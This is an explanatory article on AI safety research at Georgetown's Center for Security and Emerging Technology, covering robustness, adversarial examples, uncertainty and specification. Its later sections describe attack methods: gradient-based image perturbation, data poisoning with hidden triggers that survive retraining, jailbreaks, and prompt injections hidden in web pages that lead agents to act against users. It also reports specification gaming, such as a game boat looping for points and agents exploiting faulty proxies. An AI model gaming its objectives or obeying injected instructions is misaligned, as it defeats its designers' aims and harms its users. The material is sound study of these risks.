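# AI safety, reliability and accidents in the work of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology

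## What CSET is and what it means by AI safety

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a policy research institute in Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service in Washington, D.C. Its staff study how new technologies, especially artificial intelligence (AI), affect national and international security. Part of their work concerns AI safety, which CSET uses to mean technical research into why machine-learning systems behave in unintended ways and into tools that prevent this. Security analysts want to know whether an adversary has a better system, while safety engineers want to know whether a system will do what its owners expect and, in the extreme case, whether they could still stop it if it did not. How much attention CSET gave to that extreme case depended partly on its funders and staff, and partly on how its authors defined "AI safety".

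### Founding, leadership and readers

In January 2019, Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended $55 million over five years to start the centre. Luke Muehlhauser's *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank* (2019) marked the public launch on 28 February. The founding director was Jason Matheny, a former head of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research organisation of the U.S. intelligence community. His team included Dewey Murdick, also from IARPA; William Hannas, who had followed Chinese science and technology for the CIA; and Helen Toner, who had worked on AI policy at Open Philanthropy and then studied the Chinese AI field from Beijing. Matheny said in Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown* that demand for policy analysis of AI had grown much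 faster than the supply.

Concern about accidents was part of the case for CSET from the start, although its roster suggests an institute preoccupied with rival states. In *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, the public record of its grant, Open Philanthropy endorsed an argument by the former Navy secretary Richard Danzig that national-security officials often focus on technological superiority, which does nothing to reduce accidents. Open Philanthropy counted accidents among the most important potential risks from advanced AI, together with "emergent effects" such as arms races, and hoped that well-advised officials would take both seriously. It also feared that CSET might bring on premature regulation by drawing attention to AI as a security matter. The record does not mention people losing control of AI systems, although an accident with a very advanced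 system could take that form.

CSET announced that further grants in 2021 took the funder's total past $100 million. Murdick succeeded Matheny as director, and Toner took over from Murdick as interim executive director on 2 September 2025, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025). She still held the interim title when she testified to a Senate committee in April 2026. By August 2026 her staff page, CSET's *Helen Toner*, listed her as Executive Director.

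CSET writes mainly for congressional staff, military leaders, and defence and intelligence agencies. Its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists seven research teams, which work on military and other applications of AI, cybersecurity, biotechnology, data, governance, the workforce, and China's acquisition of foreign technology. None has "safety" in its name, though the governance team publishes on AI risk and harm. Toner listed four priorities for 2026, including more work on what progress in frontier AI means for security and governance.

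### Whose view a publication carries

CSET's issue briefs, policy briefs and data briefs have named authors who make an argument and take responsibility for it. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, for example, Toner and Acharya (2022) accept sole responsibility for any remaining defects.

Workshop reports need more careful reading. In the summer of 2025 CSET held a closed-door workshop on automated AI research, the use of AI to speed up the research and engineering that improve AI. The resulting report, *When AI Builds AI*, sets out where the invited experts agreed and disagreed, so a prediction in it belongs to the participants who made it, not to CSET. In contrast, CSET described its November 2023 report on standards for AI, which came out of workshops held jointly with the Center for a New American Security, as a summary of "our findings and recommendations".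 Readers therefore have to check whether each report relays participants' views or makes its own recommendations.

### Models, training and four kinds of danger

Machine learning is the branch of AI in which computers learn patterns from data. It produces models, which are mathematical functions that take an input, such as a photograph, and return an output, such as the label "stop sign". The output also depends on numbers inside the model called parameters, and a large model has billions of them. To train a model, a developer chooses an objective function, a formula that scores the model's performance, for instance by the share of training photographs it labels correctly. A program then repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the score. No one writes a rule for recognising stop signs, and it is hard to find one by reading the finished parameters.

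Software built this way can go wrong for two reasons. The model may encounter cases unlike the examples it learned from, and the score only approximates what the developer wants.

An *accident* is harm from an AI system's unintended failure. For example, a car drives past a stop sign half hidden by snow because its model misreads the sign. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021) attributes such failures to the fragility of machine learning, which can fail unpredictably even in its most advanced forms. In an *attack*, somebody deliberately makes another party's system fail. Toner and Acharya mention small, innocuous-looking stickers that cause a model to mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign, and their CSET colleague Andrew Lohn surveyed such methods in *Hacking AI* (2020) and *Poison in the Well* (2021). In *misuse*, the system does what its user asks, but the user wants to do harm.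 *Loss of control* means that AI systems operate outside anyone's effective control, with no clear way to regain it.

These categories overlap. Attackers often exploit weaknesses that would eventually have caused accidents, so safety researchers study attacks and accidents together. Loss of control could also begin as an accident, but after an ordinary accident someone can switch the system off, repair it and try again.

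### The 2021 definition

CSET's fullest explanation of the term is in a March 2021 overview by Tim G. J. Rudner, a machine-learning researcher, and Toner. The overview opens CSET's series *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, which had reached five briefs by 2024. It defines AI safety as research that seeks the potential causes of unintended behaviour in machine-learning systems and develops tools to make such behaviour less likely. This research focuses on technical solutions.

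Rudner and Toner explain the need for such research by contrasting machine learning with aircraft and cars. Control theory, the mathematics of keeping a physical system stable, has helped engineers validate complex machines and guarantee an extremely low chance of failure. A designer of flight controls can write equations for how the aircraft responds, define the range of conditions it must survive, and check that it stays stable within that range. Machine learning had no comparable method. No known equations describe how to recognize a stop sign from pixels, so testing a system on a thousand photographs gives little certainty about how it will handle a photograph unlike any of them. Rudner and Toner conclude that many machine learning systems cannot be used without the risk that an unforeseen scenario will make them fail.

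The contrast holds for the machinery, but air travel's safety record depends on more than control theory. Crews rehearse emergencies, mechanics follow procedures, and investigators study crashes. The overview leaves out the equivalents of these practices for AI. Rudner and Toner name two omissions, the integration of AI systems into existing networks and the training of operators to work with them, and say both deserve substantial attention. These may be the larger part of the problem for an officer who has to field a system. Other CSET researchers did address some of it, including Margarita Konaev and Husanjot Chahal, who wrote about trust between people and machines in military teams.

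The overview sorts safety problems into three categories. Robustness means that a system keeps operating within safe limits even in unfamiliar settings. Assurance means that human operators can easily analyse and understand the system; in its fuller sense it also covers monitoring the system and, when needed, stopping or correcting it. Specification is about whether the system behaves as its designer intended. A later brief in CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety* describes it as the task of conveying to a system exactly what its designers want it to do.

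The scheme comes from the AI company DeepMind. Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini, of its safety team, divided the field into specification, robustness and assurance in September 2018, in the first post on the team's research blog. According to the announcement *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*, they expected their views to evolve but thought the three areas broad enough for a useful classification. Toner and Acharya credit that post for the categories in their 2022 brief, along with a list of research topics from a fellowship run by Open Philanthropy, CSET's principal funder.

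Loss of control fits this scheme. If a system pursues the wrong goal, specification has failed, and if its operators cannot see what it is doing or halt it, assurance has failed as well. The overview's introduction does not name loss of control, however, and refers only to system failures that cause significant harm. Its concern is that a system will stop working properly in a situation its makers did not foresee.

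### Counting safety research

Toner and Acharya needed a definition they could apply to real publications. They searched CSET's Map of Science, a database that groups research papers into clusters based on citations between them. They searched for robustness under that name. For assurance, they substituted interpretability, which aims to make the inner workings of models understandable to people. For specification, they used reward learning, in which a model learns its objective from human behaviour or feedback, though this covered only part of the category.

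The search began with keywords from three documents: the DeepMind post, the fellowship list, and a 2018 review of the literature on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-like abilities. The next step was to list every cluster in which at least 5 percent of papers contained a keyword and at least half the papers were about AI, which gave 42. Reading the titles of 20 to 30 papers in each cut the list to 13. The last step was to read titles and abstracts from a random sample of each remaining cluster and drop those with less than 40 percent relevant papers, which left eight.

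| Area | Clusters | Papers | Share judged relevant, by cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | 79–96% |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | 79–86% |
| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 | 62–81% |
| All | 8 | 15,197 | 62–96% |

Toner and Acharya inferred that safety might make up less than 1 percent of AI research, since the whole map held more than 1.9 million papers in clusters devoted mainly to AI. The estimate is rough because weighting each cluster by its share of relevant papers reduces the safety count from 15,197 to about 12,700, while the search missed an unknown number of safety papers in other clusters. The brief also gives conflicting estimates of the relevant share for two reward-learning clusters, 81 and 56 percent for one and 62 and 59 percent for the other. All four estimates exceed the 40 percent threshold, so the list of eight clusters doesn't change.

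One cluster of 4,406 papers, nearly all on adversarial examples (inputs deliberately altered to make a model err), made up 29 percent of the total. Toner and Acharya wondered whether the topic's prestige had drawn attention away from related problems. Some of the imbalance may come from their own search, because their keyword list included "adversarial example" but not "distributional shift" (a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it encounters in use). They left out "distributional shift" because the phrase is common throughout machine learning.

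The keywords also included "superintelligence", "AI alignment" and "corrigibility", meaning that a system lets people correct it or shut it down. The authors found a cluster of 1,268 papers on AGI, superintelligence and the risks of AI, and estimated that 41 percent of them were relevant, just above the 40 percent threshold for inclusion. They left the cluster out of the main count and described it in an appendix because it was not mainly technical research on a particular type of safety, as their definition required.

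### A wider definition for the Observatory

CSET's data team also runs the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a collection of public data tools. One of them, the Research Almanac, tracks AI safety as a field, using a broader definition. It counts an article as safety research if the article is mainly about making AI systems work as their makers intended in real-world use, with "minimal adverse side effects". CSET staff labelled articles by this definition and revised it over several rounds. The team then wrote simple rules, many based on keywords, to identify safety articles, and kept those whose positive labels were correct at least 74 percent of the time. They used these rules to label a large set of articles, trained a classifier on the labels, and ran it on every English-language AI article in CSET's corpus.

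Work on robustness, explainability and reward specification counts as safety research, as it did in the earlier briefs. So does work on undesired bias, the alignment of AI with human values, and the monitoring and control of AI systems. User training and human-computer interaction, which Rudner and Toner had set aside, also count. Public policy research is less likely to count, and research agendas and statistical studies of research, such as Toner and Acharya's brief, ordinarily do not.

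The Observatory's definition includes alignment and control, so it comes closer to covering loss of control than either earlier account. But it counts only side effects that follow directly from a deployed system's actions, which excludes slow changes such as AI destabilising governments on a large scale. The focus on deployment also fits poorly with cases where a system does harm while its developer is still training or testing it.

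### A dispute over the word

Academic researchers disagree about the same boundary. Some divide the field into concrete problems with present systems and existential dangers from future ones. Critics of this division reply that peer-reviewed safety research does not split so neatly, because it ranges from adversarial robustness to interpretability, addresses faults in current systems, and applies ideas such as corrigibility to both near-term and distant problems. If they are right, CSET's emphasis on reliability need not have kept it away from loss of control, because work on one would often help with the other.

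Toner and Acharya's map offers some evidence against them. Based on citations, the literature on AI risk formed its own cluster, separate from the eight technical ones. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues that aimed to turn philosophical worries about AI into technical problems, was in that cluster with popular books such as Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Researchers in the two areas shared methods but do not yet seem to have been part of the same conversation. The map predates August 2021, and citation habits may have changed since.

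CSET's first safety brief, in 2019, dealt with relations between great powers, and its 2021 briefs dealt mostly with the faults of machine learning. From 2023 it added the most capable general-purpose models, then AI agents, which carry out complicated goals with little supervision, and finally automated AI research.

| Date | Publication | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers* | Paths to safety between rival states |
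| December 2020 | *Hacking AI* | Attacks on machine learning |
| March 2021 | *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, first three briefs | Overview, robustness, interpretability |
| June 2021 | *Poison in the Well* | Tampering with shared data and models |
| July 2021 | *AI Accidents* | Accidents as a policy problem |
| December 2021 | *Key Concepts*, fourth brief | Specification |
| February 2022 | *Exploring Clusters of Research* | Size and growth of safety research |
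| October 2023 | *Skating to Where the Puck Is Going* (workshop report) | Risks from the most capable models |
| November 2023 | Workshop report on AI standards | Lessons from other industries |
| June 2024 | *Key Concepts*, fifth brief | Measuring a model's uncertainty |
| October 2024 | *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* | AI agents |
| January 2026 | *When AI Builds AI* (workshop report) | Automated AI research |

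## Robustness in conditions a system was not trained for

Robustness, the first of CSET's three categories, concerns unfamiliar settings, which arise in two ways. Distributional shift can happen without anyone intending harm, when the world changes or a system's owners move it somewhere its training data did not cover. Adversarial examples, by contrast, are created deliberately.

Engineers have to test differently for distributional shift and for deliberate attacks. For distributional shift, it helps to know how often the system fails in the conditions it will probably encounter. An attacker, however, will search for a condition that causes a failure and then reuse it. A self-driving car may therefore be safe in normal use and still be vulnerable to hackers, an example from *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025).

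CSET introduced the subject to policymakers in *Robustness and Adversarial Examples* (2021), the second brief in its *Key Concepts* series. Deep neural networks, the models behind most recent progress in AI, handle inputs that differ modestly from their training data fairly well. A model that has learned to tell cats from dogs in black-and-white photographs will probably manage colour photographs too, but it cannot correctly classify a fish if its training pictures included none. That failure is easy to predict, but people cannot always tell which inputs will be unfamiliar to a model, because two photographs that look identical to a person can be far apart in the model's calculations.

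### How small changes add up

A linear classifier is the simplest model that shows why. It multiplies each input by a number, its weight, and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose the inputs are the brightness values of 10,000 pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a positive score means "stop sign". The weights average 0.1, ignoring their signs. An attacker wants to raise the score but may change each pixel by only 0.01, which most people would not notice. The attacker brightens every pixel with a positive weight and darkens every pixel with a negative one, so every change raises the score. Each pixel adds 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 on average, so 10,000 pixels add 10.

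A shift of 10 is very large. If the model converts scores to probabilities with the usual logistic function, a shift from −5 to +5 raises the probability of a stop sign from 0.7 percent to 99.3 percent.

Random changes of the same size would barely affect the score because they mostly cancel out. If every weight had a size of exactly 0.1, they would typically shift the score by 0.01 × 0.1 × √10,000 = 0.1, a hundredth of the attacker's effect. With only 100 inputs, the attacker would shift the score by 0.1 and random changes by 0.01, so the attacker's effect would be only ten times larger. This fits Lohn's (2020) observation in *Hacking AI* that models with few inputs often resist such attacks better. Image classifiers are vulnerable partly because they have many inputs, since every pixel is one.

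A neural network is not linear, but an attacker who has a copy of one can calculate how a tiny change to each pixel would alter its output. The attacker uses those figures as temporary weights to change the pixels slightly, then recalculates and repeats, keeping every pixel within the permitted limit.

Lohn altered a photograph of Healy Hall, Georgetown's best-known building, to fool a common image classifier. The classifier had first labelled the building a castle with 85.8 percent confidence, a fair guess for a model with no category for universities. After the changes, it labelled the image a triceratops with 99.9 percent confidence, though the picture looked the same to people. Lohn made many versions of the attack in an afternoon. Each took no more than 20 lines of code and ran in about a second.

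Lohn had an exact copy of the model, which a real attacker may not have. The doctored picture would probably still fool other classifiers, but making them all return "triceratops" would be harder, because forcing a particular error takes more knowledge of the target than causing just any error.

Physical objects are also harder to tamper with than image files, because distance, angle and light keep changing, but OpenAI has described adversarial pictures that still fooled a classifier after being printed and photographed with a phone. CSET's example of a stop sign with stickers comes from *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), in which black and white stickers on a real sign produced the intended misreading in every laboratory image and in 84.8 percent of video frames from a moving vehicle. In 2019 the Chinese company Tencent showed that an attack on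 the machine learning in a Tesla could make the car veer. These were all demonstrations by researchers, so they show that such attacks can work, but not that criminals or armies commonly use them.

### Why defences fail

A defender might train the model to ignore small changes, or add a detector that rejects suspicious inputs. Either approach usually protects against only some kinds of change. Lohn points out that a defence may stop attackers who limit the average change per pixel but fail against those who limit the maximum change.

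With the linear classifier, an attacker limited to an average change of 0.01 across 10,000 pixels can make a total change of 100. The attacker can spread that change invisibly over the whole picture or use it to turn 100 pixels from black to white. A defence built and tested against the first attack offers little assurance against the second.

Testers cannot check every possible input. If each pixel in a 10,000-pixel image can only be brightened or darkened by a fixed amount, there are 2 to the power of 10,000 possible pictures, a number with more than 3,000 digits. Hoffman (2021), in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense*, cites a study from February 2020 in which researchers defeated 13 defences that had appeared at leading conferences. The inventors had tested each defence against repeated attacks, so the study was evidence that their testing methods were flawed as well as their defences.

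Attackers also have an economic advantage, because retraining a model generally costs more than finding a new attack. Lohn compares the weaknesses to faults in computer hardware, which are hard to fix, and advises caution about using machine learning in national security against sophisticated opponents.

### Knowing when a prediction is unreliable

If engineers cannot make a model right in all conditions, they might at least have it signal when it is likely to be wrong. Rudner and Toner examine this idea in CSET's 2024 brief on uncertainty quantification. They want models to be calibrated, meaning that a model's stated confidence matches its actual chance of being right. Among eye scans that a calibrated model rates as 80 percent likely to show disease, about eight in ten do.

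Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions at 90 percent confidence and 700 are right. A calibrated model would have got 900 right, so this one is overconfident by 20 percentage points. A hospital that accepted its predictions without review would expect 100 errors and get 300.

Showing doctors "70 percent" whenever the model returns 90 would be correct on average, but it could still mislead them if the errors are concentrated in one group of scans. Suppose 500 of the scans resemble the training data and the model gets 450 of them right, while the other 500 come from a clinic with different equipment and it gets 250 right. The total is still 700, but the model is 90 percent accurate on the familiar scans and no better than chance on the new clinic's. A label of 70 percent would be too low for the first group and too high for the second.

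Classifiers' confidence scores are a poor guide to whether their answers are correct, for two reasons. Training rewards correct answers much more than accurate confidence, so an answer scored at 99.9 percent is not necessarily more likely to be right than one scored at 95 percent. The scores must also add up to 100 percent across the available answers. Rudner and Toner imagine a machine that reads handwritten zip codes and is given a page with a squashed bug on it. The machine must still divide its confidence among the ten digits. Developers cannot simply add a "none of the above" option, because they have no set of examples that represents everything other than a digit that a page might contain.

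Rudner and Toner compare four ways to make models better at expressing uncertainty. Deterministic methods train a model to express high uncertainty on a second set of examples from outside its main task. This works for data like those examples, but nobody can collect every kind of irrelevant or damaged input. A medical classifier that flags common image faults may still fail on images from another hospital's scanner.

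Ensembling trains several models and measures how much their predictions differ. If five models put the chance of disease at 95, 20, 70, 40 and 75 percent, the average is 60 percent and the standard deviation is about 27 points, so a doctor should be wary of the average. Ensembling often gives good estimates of uncertainty in practice, but it takes more computation than using a single model, and all five models may give the same wrong answer.

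Conformal prediction gives a range that is mathematically guaranteed to contain the true value at a chosen rate. A weather forecaster could promise that 95 of every 100 ranges will contain the day's actual maximum temperature. A range of 82–88°F would then indicate more uncertainty than one of 83–85°F. The guarantee assumes that new data come from the same process as the old data, and users often cannot detect when this is no longer true. Rudner and Toner observe that the assumption would not hold in any of the applications they discuss where models tend to fail and a warning would be useful.

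Bayesian inference assigns probabilities to the possible values of each model parameter, so that uncertainty about the parameters carries through to the prediction. In principle, this represents the model's uncertainty accurately. However, exact calculation is not feasible for modern neural networks, and the approximations researchers use do not guarantee that accuracy.

These methods improve on ordinary confidence scores in most settings. Rudner and Toner recommend them as an additional layer of safety but warn designers not to let an uncertainty estimate create false confidence. Uncertainty is harder to estimate for language models, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" answer the same question equally well but require the model to predict different words. Deliberate attacks are an even harder problem. The model was more confident about the altered picture of Healy Hall than about the original,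 so an operator who relied on high scores would have trusted the wrong result.

### Poisoned data and shared tools

CSET's cybersecurity researchers concentrated on deliberate attacks. Lohn sorted these into the usual categories of computer security, which are integrity, confidentiality and availability. Integrity attacks make a system err, either by altering the inputs to a trained model (adversarial examples) or by altering the data it learns from (data poisoning). Confidentiality attacks extract secrets. An attacker who sends a system enough queries may be able to copy the model or work out whether a particular patient's record was in its training data. Availability attacks slow a system down or stop it.

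A model that resists one kind of attack may still be vulnerable to another. A simple model with few inputs is harder to fool, but one trained on the records of five people may reveal a lot about each of them. Freezing a model prevents further poisoning, but it also prevents its owners from updating it as adversarial examples improve.

*Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021) traces the problem to resources that many developers share. In 2016, Google's engineers found that neural networks could cut the code in its translation products from 500,000 lines to 500. Those 500 lines depended on TensorFlow, a free software library with 2.5 million lines, and on large amounts of data and long training. Many image classifiers start from ImageNet, a public collection of more than 14 million labelled pictures. Developers also download finished models and adapt them, often without access to the data used to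 train them.

An attacker who corrupts one of these resources may reach everyone who uses it. The simplest method is to change labels, for example by labeling a fighter jet as a passenger jet, though a careful curator might notice. In subtler demonstrations, researchers left the labels correct but made almost invisible changes to pictures of frogs, which caused a model to mistake planes for frogs. A poisoned model can also behave normally until it receives a particular trigger, and may keep this hidden response even after its new owner retrains it.

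The amount of tampering required varies widely. Lohn notes that one altered example is sometimes enough to harm a model's performance, while Hoffman writes that an attacker might need to tamper with only 1 percent of training samples to plant a trigger. In a collection the size of ImageNet, 1 percent would be about 140,000 pictures, which would not be easy to alter unnoticed.

Lohn recommended that defence and intelligence agencies look for such attacks before adversaries do and list the most critical shared resources, which the government could then evaluate and distribute from a trusted source. He also wanted the United States to open an international discussion about which targets should be off limits. He had argued in *Hacking AI* that the drawbacks of using these methods offensively often outweigh the benefits, partly because the United States has so much to lose if AI is insecure. These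 ideas come from the security frame and suit the threat Lohn describes, because any control the owner of a system loses in his examples goes to a human attacker, whereas in a loss of control nobody would have it.

Later events support his concern about shared data. Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS, 2026) describes manipulations of Wikipedia and of LAION, a large public collection of captioned images, which demonstrated that small changes can enter the data used to train large models. INSS also describes the Russia-linked Pravda Network, which has placed manipulated material in open sources, including some language editions of Wikipedia. A developer may later collect that material for training, or a chatbot may retrieve it when answering a question. This establishes a route for poisoning, but not how much poisoning has changed any particular model.

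CSET returned to the subject in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, April 2023), a workshop report that also covered the legal implications.

### The trade-off between accuracy and robustness

Hoffman explains why removing some of these weaknesses often makes a model less accurate. A model that learns to distinguish wolves from huskies may rely on snow in the background, because most of its wolf pictures contain snow. An attacker can exploit this by adding a snow-like pattern to a picture of a husky. The developer can train the model to disregard snow, but it will then make more mistakes on ordinary pictures, because snow was useful evidence.

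Hoffman imagines a choice between two self-driving cars. The more accurate one crashes once in a million miles under normal conditions, and the other crashes once in 100,000 miles but is more robust to attack. Over ten million miles, the accurate car would have about 10 ordinary crashes and the robust car about 100. The robust car is safer only if attackers would cause over 90 more crashes in the accurate car than in the robust one over the same distance. Most buyers would reasonably prefer the accurate car.

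The calculation is different for an antivirus program, because it exists to stop attackers. Suppose an accurate model catches 99 percent of ordinary malware but none of the malware that criminals have disguised to fool it, while a hardened model catches 95 percent of both. The accurate model catches more malware overall as long as the disguised share is below about 4 percent, since 0.99 × 0.96 is roughly 0.95. But that share will not stay constant, because criminals who learn which model is in use have a reason to disguise more of their files.

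Hoffman regards cyber defence as an especially hard setting for robustness. Attackers can probe a system continually, and what fools one model often fools others built for the same task. Attackers also produce much of the data that defensive models learn from, so they can train an intrusion detector to accept their presence as normal. Defenders cannot avoid this danger by refusing new data, because threats keep changing.

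The evidence that accuracy and robustness conflict in general is weaker. Hoffman says only that they may be fundamentally in conflict, and acknowledges that only a tiny fraction of robustness research deals with cybersecurity. Researchers have also found training methods that make systems robust with less loss of accuracy.

### Containing a fragile model

Lohn and Hoffman both temper their pessimism by arguing that a system can be sound without a sound model. If a car's camera mistakes a stop sign for a 45 mph speed limit sign, the car may still stop because its laser detects crossing traffic or its map shows an intersection. Malware that fools a classifier must still do something harmful to be useful, so defenders can run a suspicious file in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and watch what it does. Hoffman reports that most laboratory attacks that fool malware classifiers pose little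 real threat, because the altered files stop working or other tools catch them.

The strength of this reply depends on whether the safeguards fail independently. If two checks each miss 5 percent of attacks and their failures are unrelated, 25 attacks in 10,000 will get past both. The number may be 500 if the checks share a blind spot, and an attacker will look for those cases. Hoffman notes that separately trained models can learn the same misleading patterns. Combining different kinds of evidence is better, because a sticker that confuses a camera does not alter a laser's measurement of distance.

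Containment can also block more harmless files. If each of the two checks wrongly blocks 2 percent of them, and either check can block a file, together they will block nearly 4 percent. Part of the trade-off has moved from the model to the system around it. Some defenders can accept this trade-off and make it deliberately. Microsoft's antivirus service, for example, includes three models that learn only the signs of malicious files, so criminals can't deceive them by adding harmless-looking features. The models are less accurate overall, but Microsoft knows which trick they resist and uses other tools alongside them.

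Hoffman's remaining doubt is about scale. Companies want machine learning in cyber defence partly because it can act without constant human supervision, but that supervision is one of the safeguards that make fragile models tolerable. As more defenders rely on the same vendors, data and open-source tools, their safeguards also become less independent. Safeguards can therefore make up for a fragile model in a car with several kinds of sensor, but they are much less dependable in a cyber defence where every layer learns from the same poisoned source.

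### Language models and agents

Large language models, which produce text and increasingly operate other software, are open to the same kind of attack. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to provide something its developer meant it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page, and the model acts on them against its user's wishes.

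In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) defeated 12 recent defences against such attacks, most of them more than 90 percent of the time. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had used fixed lists of attacks or weak automated searches. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample resources and let them adapt to each defence. This repeats, for language models, the result that Hoffman cited from 2020. Nasr and colleagues tested each defence in isolation, so their figures do not measure how often an attack would defeat a system with several layers of defence, or how often criminals succeed in practice.

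*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) comes closer to testing containment, with experiments on filters around an AI agent. One filter rewrites the material returned by the agent's tools and removes suspected injections. It stopped most standard attacks, but a noticeable share succeeded once the attacker adapted to it. Agents that browse the web also work from what appears on the screen, which gives attackers another way to inject instructions. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) describes adaptive testing of these agents' defences as still limited in scope, and compares several classes of defence against attackers who revise their attempts for each one.

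When an image classifier makes an error, it produces a wrong label, which hurts no one until another part of the system acts on it. An agent may act on its own error, for example by sending a message or deleting a file. A filter that uses a language model to inspect text may share the weaknesses of the model it protects, so it is a poor counterpart to the car's laser. Restrictions on what an agent can do are a closer counterpart, since they do not depend on reading the text correctly. An agent without access to a bank account cannot pay a thief even if a web page instructs it to. However, the same restriction prevents it from paying its owner's bills.

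## Specification and the gap between what is asked and what is meant

A system can also fail in familiar conditions, without an attacker, because its developers trained it on the wrong objective. Rudner and Toner discuss this problem in *Specification in Machine Learning* (December 2021), the fourth brief in CSET's *Key Concepts* series.

Training requires a score that a computer can calculate, and developers can rarely calculate what they want. They therefore use a proxy, a simpler quantity that they expect to track their aim. Some proxies work well, such as training a classifier to make as few errors as possible on a fixed set of labelled pictures when the aim is to be right about any picture. Developers who want sensible replies to any question can train a model to predict the next word of a text. That proxy is powerful but imperfect. For example, a model may learn that racist language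 is likely to follow words about a marginalised group.

Rudner and Toner give three reasons why good proxies are hard to find. Complicated aims do not fit into simple formulas. Systems struggle to learn even simple objectives when success depends on a long series of decisions. Designers also cannot foresee every situation, especially if the system will work at a scale outside human experience.

### Ideal, design and revealed specification

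The brief's main example is a robot that carries a mug. Its *ideal specification* is a hypothetical full description of what the designer wants, which is for the robot to move the mug from one place to another in a certain time without breaking the mug or anything else. The *design specification* is the proxy that the designer builds in, such as a formula that rewards the robot for keeping its distance from other objects and penalises it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place. The *revealed specification* is what the robot does once people use it.

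That formula has no term for a broken mug. Suppose the robot starts each delivery with 100 points and loses 2 for every second it takes. Setting the mug down gently takes 20 seconds, and dropping it the last few inches takes 10. The gentle delivery scores 60 and the drop scores 80, so training favours the drop. But if the drop breaks the mug, and the designer would give up 100 points to avoid that, the drop is worth −20 to the designer. The proxy then ranks the two deliveries in the wrong order.

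A penalty for breakage helps only if it is large enough. With a penalty of 10 points, the drop would still score higher, by 70 to 60, and the penalty must exceed 20 points to reverse the order. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, call this error misweighting, because the formula includes the right considerations in the wrong proportions. In an ontological error, the designer uses the wrong quantity to measure the right concept, such as judging congestion by average speed when journey time is what matters. In a scope error, the designer measures only part of the problem. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

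### Specification gaming

A system games its specification when it meets its stated objective in a way that defeats the purpose. Many researchers call this reward hacking. Rudner and Toner's best-known example is a boat in a racing video game that looped endlessly in a harbour, repeatedly setting itself on fire, because this earned more points than finishing the race.

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) explain in *Specification gaming*, a DeepMind post, that the boat's designers rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the course to encourage it towards the finish. Intermediate rewards like these make a long task easier to learn, but they can change which behaviour earns the most. If finishing earned 1,000 points once and each loop of the harbour earned 50, looping would earn more from the twenty-first loop onwards.

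In a simpler case, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm turned the red block upside down. Someone comparing learning algorithms might count this as a success, since the algorithm found an easy way to get a high score, but someone who wanted the blocks stacked would not. Krakovna and colleagues put the flipped block on the same spectrum as the move with which the Go program AlphaGo surprised human experts in 2016, and say they have no objective way to separate the two kinds of solution. Whether a surprising solution is brilliant or a cheat depends on what the designer meant, which the designer may never have written down.

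The problem can get worse as agents become more capable. Pan and colleagues trained agents on nine deliberately faulty proxies for the true objectives in four simulated environments (traffic, pandemic policy, a video game and blood-sugar control). As the agents became more capable, their scores on the true objective fell for five of the proxies, and for four of those the drop was sudden.

In one traffic simulation, average speed was the proxy for the true aim of short journeys. Smaller models let a car merge onto the highway, while larger ones stopped it on the ramp so that it would not slow the others down. If nine cars travel at 60 miles per hour while a tenth stands still, the average speed is 54. If the tenth car merges and all ten slow to 50, the average is lower, so the proxy favours keeping that car on the ramp indefinitely.

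Pan and colleagues chose the faulty proxies themselves, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often commercial systems go wrong. Their result does mean that a developer who tests an objective on a small model and sees good behaviour cannot assume that a larger model will behave the same way, even if the proxy and the true aim usually rise together.

### Faults that testing does not catch

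Rudner and Toner tell policymakers not to worry much about absurd failures such as burning boats, because engineers usually notice them before release. They are more concerned about faults that appear slowly or only when many people use a system.

| Case | Ideal specification | Design specification | Revealed specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Résumé screening at Amazon | Rate strong candidates highly | Rate résumés highly if they resemble those of past hires | Lower ratings for résumés with words associated with women |
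| Recommendations on social media | Keep users engaged without radicalising any of them | Maximise time on the site, clicks and similar measures | Disinformation and extremist material for some users |
| Annual staff training | Staff understand a subject | Staff attend a session once a year | Staff sit through it and mostly ignore it |

Amazon's hiring tool gave applicants one to five stars. Its engineers worked on it for several months before they discovered that it marked down phrases such as "women's chess club captain". It is unclear how much Amazon used the tool. Harm from such a fault would be an accident in CSET's sense, like the fictional chip-factory failure in Arnold and Toner's *AI Accidents*.

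Rudner and Toner's social media example assumes that Facebook and YouTube wanted to keep users engaged without radicalising them. If a company cared only about engagement, its system did what the company intended, and the harm fell on other people. The brief allows for this, noting that a well-specified system can still do harm if its designer is malicious or indifferent. The distinction matters to regulators because better engineering helps only companies that want a different result. The companies have since changed how they use engagement measures, partly to reduce such problems, though Rudner and Toner were not sure that the changes had worked.

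### Three ways to convey an aim

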